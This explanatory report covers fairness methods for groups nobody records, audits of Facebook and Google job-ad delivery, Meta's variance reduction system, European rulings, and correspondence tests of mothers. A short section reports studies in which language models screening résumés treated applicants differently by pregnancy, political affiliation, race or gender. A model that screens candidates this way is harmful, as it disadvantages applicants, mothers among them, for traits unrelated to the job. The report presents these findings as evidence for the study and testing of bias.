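Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second program that predicts people's gender or race from the classifier's predictions. It more than halved the gender gap, which is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies people in each income class (high earners and everyone else). But the classifier then changed its prediction for 19% of people when "husband" was changed to "wife", up from 15% with ordinary training.

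An experiment by Weber and colleagues shows that a developer can reduce a gender gap while making a classifier more sensitive to a feature closely related to gender, which could harm a subgroup of women. They conclude that a group method may result in unfair treatment of a subgroup such as unmarried women, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it swapped only "husband" and "wife" and never compared married women with unmarried ones.

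Yurochkin and colleagues built their individually fair classifier in three steps:

1. They found the combination of features that best predicts gender.
2. They defined a distance between people that ignores differences in this combination, in gender and in race.
3. During training, the program repeatedly looked for altered records, close to the real ones by this distance, on which the classifier did badly. It then trained the classifier to do better on them.

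The program learned to ignore the difference between husbands and wives, without being instructed to, because that difference overlaps with the features that predict gender. But the first step requires a record of gender, so the method extends protection from a recorded attribute to features related to it. Parents would benefit only as far as parenthood overlaps with gender or race.

A second experiment required no protected attributes. A classifier that rates words as positive or negative gave higher scores to names common among white Americans than to names common among black Americans. Yurochkin and colleagues took about 11,000 names from a list of popular baby names in New York and trained the classifier to ignore the differences among them. The racial gap fell from 7.0 to 0.3 on the classifier's scale. The gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" also fell,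 from 4.1 to 0.2, although the list contained only names. When they used only the 94 names from the test, the racial gap was even smaller but the food gap was 1.1, so a short list apparently protects less well against differences it does not include.

A developer could try something similar for parents by listing phrases that should make no difference in a job application, such as "parental leave" and "sabbatical". Nobody would have to know which applicants have children. This method would not help a mother whose application says only that she was out of work for two years.

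### When the distance depends on missing facts

How similar two applicants are may depend on something the employer hasn't recorded. Suppose two women have the same skills, but one has a two-year gap in her work history. A panel that sees only their records might set the distance between them at 0.3, which allows their chances of an interview to differ by 30 percentage points. If the panel knew that the gap was parental leave, it might set the distance at 0.

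The Apple credit card may be an example. After customers complained in 2019 that it gave women lower limits, Weber and colleagues speculated that Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued it, had penalized homemakers by looking at personal income and ignoring household finances. A distance based on household finances would treat a homemaker and her working husband alike, but only if the bank had that information.

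Metric multifairness, the weaker requirement that Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed, doesn't remove this difficulty. For every set S of pairs in a chosen collection, it requires

average of |p(x) − p(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where p(x) is a person's chance of a yes, d is the distance and τ is a small tolerance.

Suppose 30 of 45 women with a career break took it to raise children. A fully informed panel puts these 30 at distance 0 from similar women without a break, and the other 15 at distance 0.3. If S pairs each of the 45 with a similar woman without a break, the average distance is 0.1. A classifier can then lower the chances of every woman with a break by ten percentage points and still comply, although individual fairness would allow no reduction for the 30 mothers. An auditor could prevent this by adding the set of pairs that involve mothers, but would need to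 know who the mothers are.

### Training for the people a model serves worst

A developer can also protect unrecorded groups by focusing on improving a model for the people it works worst for. Suppose a speech recognition system has 1,000 users, and the 100 with the most errors have an average error rate of 30%. No group of 100 or more users can then have an average above 30%, whatever its members have in common. If the developer reduces that figure to 20%, the limit falls to 20% for every group of this size, including groups nobody has thought of.

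Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a version of this idea called distributionally robust optimization. The developer chooses α, the share of the population that the smallest protected group makes up. Each person's loss measures how badly the model does for them, and training minimizes

C × √( E[ max(loss − η, 0)² ] ) + η, where C = √( 2(1/α − 1)² + 1 ).

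The training program also chooses the threshold η. People whose loss is below η don't affect the square root, and squaring gives extra weight to the largest losses. Protecting smaller groups increases C, from about 2.3 when α is 40% to 12.8 when it is 10%, so training concentrates more on the worst results. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the minimized quantity is at least as large as the average loss of any group with a share of α or more.

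If a service retrains on its own users' data and its model works badly for a minority, some members of that minority leave, the next model has less data about them, and it works even worse for them. In a simulation with two groups that started out equal, ordinary training usually caused one group's accuracy to collapse after about 300 rounds. With the new method, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

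Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text prediction on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers typed tweets in one dialect or the other, rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. The new method raised the median rating for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for the majority dialect were slightly worse.

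The people with the highest losses may have nothing in common except errors in their records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are mislabeled and have an average loss of 0.9, while a real minority of 100 people has an average loss of 0.4. The tenth with the highest losses then consists mostly or entirely of mislabeled records. Training will fit the model to those errors, and the only guarantee for the minority is that its loss is no more than about 0.9. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can be fair to unknown groups and also resist bad data. They consider their own method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

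*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) limits extra weight to people in groups that the features can define. Bharti and colleagues describe it as training for the worst case over a vast set of subgroups, on the reasoning that any good proxy for a sensitive attribute would be among them. Scattered wrong labels should get less weight because they rarely form a group that features can define, but a group that no feature reveals also loses protection.

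Neither low loss nor multicalibration guarantees equal access. A model can correctly predict that every mother is qualified even if no mother sees the advertisement. A model that accurately reproduces managers' past rejections of mothers also has a low loss.

The developer could instead define the loss as each woman's chance of missing the advertisement. If the advertisement never reaches the 40 mothers, the worst-off 40% of women have an average loss of 1. Giving every woman a 50% chance of seeing it would reduce this to 0.5. However, only the platform can estimate those chances, because they depend on every competitor's bids.

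### Choosing a substitute

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining two files | Features with decisions in one file, features with the attribute in another | The group's true rate is within a stated range | The range is often too wide to show who does worse |
| Proxy groups | Features, outcomes and the proxy's error rate | An upper limit on the true group's violation | The limit can be meaningless for small groups |
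| Individual fairness | A distance between any two people | Similar people get similar decisions | The distance may leave out facts that nobody recorded |
| Metric multifairness | Distances for a sample of pairs | Similar treatment on average over each set of pairs in a collection | An unrecorded group can't define a set of pairs |
| Worst-case training | Outcomes and a minimum group size | An upper limit on the average loss of every group of that size | Wrong labels attract the most weight, and low loss doesn't ensure access |

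Only the first method directly addresses an auditor's question about whether mothers see a job advertisement. Worst-case training is more useful to a developer who can't identify the groups at risk, as with a speech recognition system.

Combining files and using proxies both require someone to have recorded parental status for a similar population. Surveying the women themselves is better, if the auditor can do it. With a random sample of 100 mothers, the auditor could estimate their rate to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, whereas the narrowest range for mothers in the career-break table was 38 points wide.

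## What tests of real advertising and hiring systems have found

No published study appears to have measured the whole pattern that Dwork and Ilvento described, in which competitors outbid an employer for new mothers and a correction for gender then leaves the mothers out. Researchers have measured parts of it. Advertising platforms report an advertisement's audience by gender and age, so studies of advertising can compare women with men but can't identify the mothers. Studies of hiring can identify them because the researchers invent the applicants and decide which ones have children.

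### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries. It offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and they asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. Their maximum bid was the same for men and women, initially $0.20 per click.

| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Extra showings to men | Extra bid that Facebook suggested for women |
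|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747,000 | 650,000 | 15% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 663,000 | 496,000 | 34% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,000 | 284,000 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 308,000 | 225,000 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 402,000 | 330,000 | 22% | 8 cents |

Overall, Facebook showed the advertisement to men 28% more often than to women. Women who saw it clicked on it more often than men did (0.17% against 0.13%), so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling, so Lambrecht and Tucker found no sign that the algorithm had learned local prejudice.

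Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that other advertisers were willing to pay more for women's attention. The last column of the table comes from bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers, which they collected separately. The recommended bid was about 5 cents higher for women on average, and the difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44, when many women have young children. They also examined a retailer of household goods that had advertised to men and women separately. Women who clicked were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, which would justify paying more to reach them.

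This evidence on competing bids is indirect, and Lambrecht and Tucker call it suggestive rather than conclusive. The suggested bid for women aged 45 to 54 was only 3 cents higher than for men of the same age, yet those men saw the advertisement 37% more often. The careers website paid almost exactly the same for a click from a woman as for one from a man, about 12 cents. That may be because it had set one maximum bid, so it lost the more expensive auctions to reach women and paid only for the cheaper ones it won.

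Small tests on other platforms, all in the United States, found a similar pattern. Google's display network showed a similar advertisement 38,000 times to men and 26,817 times to women, and Twitter showed one 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women. Instagram showed one 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women, but women there clicked less often than men, so the algorithm may have been responding to their clicks as well as to the price of advertising to them. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said the problem would apply to any product or service, including housing, insurance and health care.

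Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to correct the gender gap with a separate campaign for women. Facebook doesn't let employers exclude either gender from a job advertisement, so it rejected the campaign. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, the job advertiser closes the gender gap by bidding on more women, but a real employer on Facebook could not have done so openly.

The results fit the first half of that example, in which a seller of household goods outbids a job advertiser to reach women. They don't show whether the women who missed the careers advertisement were mothers. Retailers might be paying more to reach women in general, and the advertisement might have reached mothers and other women of the same age equally often.

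### Price and predicted interest

Facebook's auction doesn't simply go to the highest bidder. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the winner is the advertisement with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely this particular person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

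Suppose two advertisements have the same quality. An employer bids $2 per click, and Facebook's model predicts that a new mother and another woman each have a 1% chance of clicking, so the job advertisement is worth 2 cents for each of them. A pram maker bids $3 per click, and the model predicts a 1% chance for the new mother and 0.2% for the other woman, so the pram advertisement is worth 3 cents and 0.6 cents. The new mother sees the pram advertisement and the other woman sees the job advertisement, even though the employer's bid and the predicted chance of clicking on the job advertisement were the same for both.

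Women can also miss a job advertisement because the model predicts that they won't click on it. An auditor who finds a gender gap therefore has to work out whether price, predicted interest or something else caused it.

For their 2015 paper *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta tested Google with simulated people. Their program opened hundreds of browsers, set the gender in Google's advertising settings to male for half of them and female for the rest, and sent them all to the same job websites. It then recorded the advertisements that Google showed them on a news site. Advertisements for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the simulated men and 318 times for the simulated women.

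Since the browsers differed only in the gender setting, that setting must have caused the difference. But Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the coaching service had targeted men, Google's algorithm had favored them, or other advertisers had outbid the service for women. A researcher could adapt the method to parenthood by having half the simulated women browse for baby clothes. That would test how Google treats someone who behaves like a mother online, which may differ from how it treats actual mothers.

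Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought real Facebook advertisements in 2019 for *Discrimination through Optimization*. When they raised the daily budget for the same advertisement from $1 to $50, the share of men in its audience fell from more than 55% to less than 45%. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, and is more direct evidence than the suggested bids because the researchers changed the spending themselves. They also found that an advertisement's content could affect who saw it far more than its budget did. With the same targeting, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

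Tests by the campaign group Global Witness in 2022 and 2023 found similar differences in Europe. Facebook showed 90.9% of advertisements for jobs such as mechanic to men and 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher to women, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The higher price of reaching women evidently doesn't keep every job advertisement away from them. If the model predicts that women are much more likely to click on an advertisement, that higher action rate can outweigh a rival's higher bid.

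A platform could defend such results by arguing that more men are qualified mechanics. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested this kind of explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar qualifications, one at an employer with mostly male staff and the other at an employer with mostly female staff. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. Both advertisements ran at the same time with the same audience and budget. Facebook showed the Domino's job to a larger proportion of men, which differences in qualification can't explain. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

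Using pairs removes differences in qualification, but it also removes much of the effect of competition, because both advertisements face the same rivals. If pram makers outbid both employers for every new mother, neither job advertisement reaches any new mothers, and comparing the two shows nothing unusual. The design that best isolates the platform's predictions is therefore poorly suited to testing Dwork and Ilvento's example.

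### Meta's variance reduction system

In June 2022 Meta settled a case that the US Justice Department had brought over the delivery of housing advertisements. It agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements while they are running. It works as follows:

1. Meta estimates how the people eligible to see an advertisement divide by gender, age and estimated race or ethnicity.
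2. The advertisement runs without adjustment until people have seen it a fixed number of times, k.
3. Meta counts those showings by group, adding random noise to protect individuals' privacy, and compares the shares with the eligible population.
4. If the shares differ, a controller raises the advertisement's value in some of the next auctions, aiming to bring them closer.
5. After every further k showings, Meta measures the shares again and the controller adjusts its strategy.

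The controller never receives a person's gender, age or race. It uses a summary of each person's past behavior with content and advertisements, and was trained in simulations to recognize which kinds of boost tend to reduce the differences. If each round covers 15 showings of an advertisement (k = 15), the controller can adjust 1,000 times for an advertisement shown 15,000 times, but only ten times for one shown 150 times. Meta therefore expects it to work less well for advertisements that are shown fewer times.

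The controller responds to a gap whatever its cause, including competition in the auction. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, half of the eligible people were women, but the job advertisement at first reached 50 men and 30 women, so women received 37.5% of the showings. The system would measure a shortfall of 12.5 percentage points and boost the advertisement in some auctions.

A large enough boost could win some auctions for new mothers against the home-goods advertiser. But reaching new mothers brings the controller no closer to its target than reaching other women, because the measured gap doesn't depend on which women see the advertisement. A boost of a given size also wins more auctions for women whom rivals value less, so the easiest way to close the gap is to reach more women without young children.

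The system doesn't measure parental status. Meta's account includes it elsewhere in a long list of protected characteristics that includes familial status, pregnancy, breastfeeding and family responsibilities. Meta tries to find features that may identify these characteristics and remove them from the models that deliver housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States and Canada. This may stop a model from predicting that mothers are less interested in a job. This removal doesn't apply to the pram maker's advertisement, so a model can still use such features to predict who is likely to buy a pram.

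The omission is most striking for housing because the Fair Housing Act protects families with children. A landlord's ad could match the eligible audience by gender, age and estimated race yet reach hardly any parents.

Measuring the gaps for gender and age separately can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. As in the four-cell example, both gaps can be 0 while young women see the advertisement far less often than older women. Meta acknowledges that a lack of demographic data makes it hard to extend the system to other groups, and "even more so for considering intersectionality".

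The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the gap had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The court was due to oversee the agreement until June 27, 2026.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, published in 2025. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers point out that the settlement would let Meta close a gap by reducing access for the better-off group. They also tested a simpler alternative, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

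They also criticize the settlement for counting showings instead of people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 50 men and twice to each of 25 women, the showings are equal, but it has reached twice as many men. An advertiser could therefore satisfy the settlement by repeatedly showing a job to the same few women. Lambrecht and Tucker had found that women who saw their careers advertisement tended to see it more often than men did.

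### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have ruled on Facebook's job advertisements, both after complaints involving Global Witness. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly by gender. The institute found that Facebook had mainly shown "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

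The claimants didn't have to prove how the algorithm worked, because Global Witness's figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' law firm, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. That made Meta, as the provider, responsible for checking its algorithm for stereotyping and counteracting any it found.

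On October 10, 2025, France's Défenseur des droits found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender, which it called indirect discrimination based on sex. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, it recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to respond. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta publicly rejected the ruling in November.

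Neither body can force Meta to comply. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains that the French body's decisions are not binding. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a deadline. If it still does nothing, the Défenseur can publish a special report that names it.

The Dutch approach could help mothers, because a claimant with good delivery figures can shift the burden of explanation to the platform. But the claimant first needs those figures. Global Witness could use the gender breakdown that Facebook gives advertisers, but Facebook offers no equivalent for parents. Both findings also concern gender stereotyping, so Meta could respond to them with gender targets alone.

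### Applications from invented mothers

Ad delivery is only the first stage of hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into finding candidates, screening them, selecting among them and evaluating those hired. Direct discrimination is hard to prove at any of these stages because an investigator has to vary the sensitive attribute while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

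A correspondence test uses invented applicants. The tester writes two equally good applications, adds a sign of parenthood to one, and sends both to the same employer. After repeating this many times, the tester compares how often each version gets a reply. The test doesn't require existing records of who has children, because the tester chooses which applicants appear to be parents.

The best-known test of this kind for mothers is *Getting a Job*, which the sociologists Shelley Correll, Stephen Benard and In Paik published in 2007. They sent 1,276 applications to 638 US employers over 18 months. Each employer received two applications from people of the same gender, one of whom was a parent, as the application made clear with details such as work for a parent-teacher association. The employers called back these shares of the applicants:

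| | With children | Without children | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.1% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Men | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All | 4.1% | 4.7% | 4.4% |

Women without children got more than twice as many callbacks as mothers, but an auditor who compared only women with men would find that women did slightly better, and one who compared only parents with everyone else would find a small difference. The experiment therefore comes close to the four-cell example of fairness gerrymandering. Each of the four groups had about 320 applications and between 9 and 21 callbacks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, and the apparent advantage for fathers could be due to chance.

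An audit for subgroup fairness might also miss the problem, even if it includes parental status. Mothers made up a quarter of the applicants, and their callback rate was 1.3 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.013, or about 0.003. An audit with a limit of 0.005 would allow this gap. When an employer calls back very few people, every gap in percentage points is small, so an auditor needs to set a much lower limit or compare ratios.

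Correll and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which students rated similar applications. The students recommended hiring 84% of the women without children but only 47% of the mothers, and proposed a starting salary $11,000 lower for mothers. They did not penalize fathers. Because the applicants were equally qualified, the students must have been reacting to motherhood itself.

The tests measure how an applicant is treated when she reveals that she has children. A mother who doesn't mention her children might be treated like any other woman, unless something else reveals that she has them. Results can also vary with the type of job. Fabris and colleagues report that most field experiments find discrimination against women in male-dominated occupations and against men in female-dominated ones. An average over many occupations can therefore hide both effects.

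### Language models that read résumés

Many employers now use software to screen applications. A language model can infer from a résumé that an applicant is a parent, even if the employer's database has no field for it, because the résumé may mention maternity leave, a job-sharing arrangement or a school committee. Fabris and colleagues warn that résumés and video interviews contain much information about sensitive attributes, from which models can learn stereotypes. Deleting names and answers about family status therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat mothers like other applicants.

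Correspondence tests are far cheaper to run on these models than on employers. *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2023 paper by Akshaj Kumar Veldanda and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama on résumés that differed only in race, gender, parental leave, pregnancy or political affiliation. The models had to match the résumés to job categories and summarize them. Their performance was consistent across race and gender but varied with pregnancy and political affiliation.

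An employer who tested these models only by swapping men's and women's names could have missed the effect of pregnancy. But the models are now several generations old, and matching a résumé to a broad category such as teaching is easier than choosing among qualified teachers. The findings are a reason to test current models for bias against parents, but they are weak evidence of what those tests would show.

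The wording of the task can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported that models that seemed unbiased with a simple prompt became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks varied race and gender, not parenthood, but a test of parental leave should use the employer's actual prompt for the same reason.

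Testing how a hiring model treats career gaps requires more than two versions of a résumé. Suppose a model recommends 50% of applicants with no gap, 45% with a two-year gap for study and 30% with a two-year gap for parental leave. The rate for parental leave is 20 points lower than for no gap, but part of that difference is a penalty for time away from work. The 15-point difference between parental leave and study leave better isolates the effect of parenthood. The tester should also compare men and women who took parental leave, since the model may penalize only one group.

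Even a carefully designed correspondence test doesn't measure who finds out about a job, because its applicants are invented. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, none of the new mothers saw the advertisement. The employer could give invented mothers as many interviews as other women and pass the test, although no real mother had applied.

### How to measure the whole pattern

The table lists each step in Dwork and Ilvento's example with the most direct evidence for it.

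| Step | Evidence | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Other advertisers pay more to reach women | Bids suggested by Facebook | Women and men |
| A job advertisement with a low budget reaches fewer women | The budget experiment by Ali and colleagues | Women and men |
| Other advertisers pay even more to reach new mothers | No direct measurement | – |
| A correction reduces the gender gap | Outside tests of Meta's system | Women and men |
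| New mothers still miss the advertisement | No direct measurement | – |

Researchers could fill both gaps by adapting a method that Ali and colleagues used for race. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report where they are. Ali and colleagues used public voter records to build an audience of white people in some areas and black people in others, so they could tell viewers' race from the location reports.

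To test for differences by parenthood, researchers could recruit new mothers and other women of similar age and experience. They would show the same job advertisement to each group separately, at the same time and with the same budget per person, and compare the share of each group that saw it. If the true rates were 5% for mothers and 10% for the other women, about 430 women in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

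The researchers could look for the cause by paying for views of the advertisement instead of clicks. Predicted clicks should then matter less, so a remaining gap would suggest that competition was the cause. They could also run the test with and without a correction for gender to see whether the additional showings went to mothers.

Facebook might reject these campaigns, as it rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's advertisement for women only, so the researchers would probably need its cooperation. The volunteers could tell the researchers whether they are parents, so Facebook would not have to collect or guess that information. It would only have to report how many people in each group had seen the advertisement.
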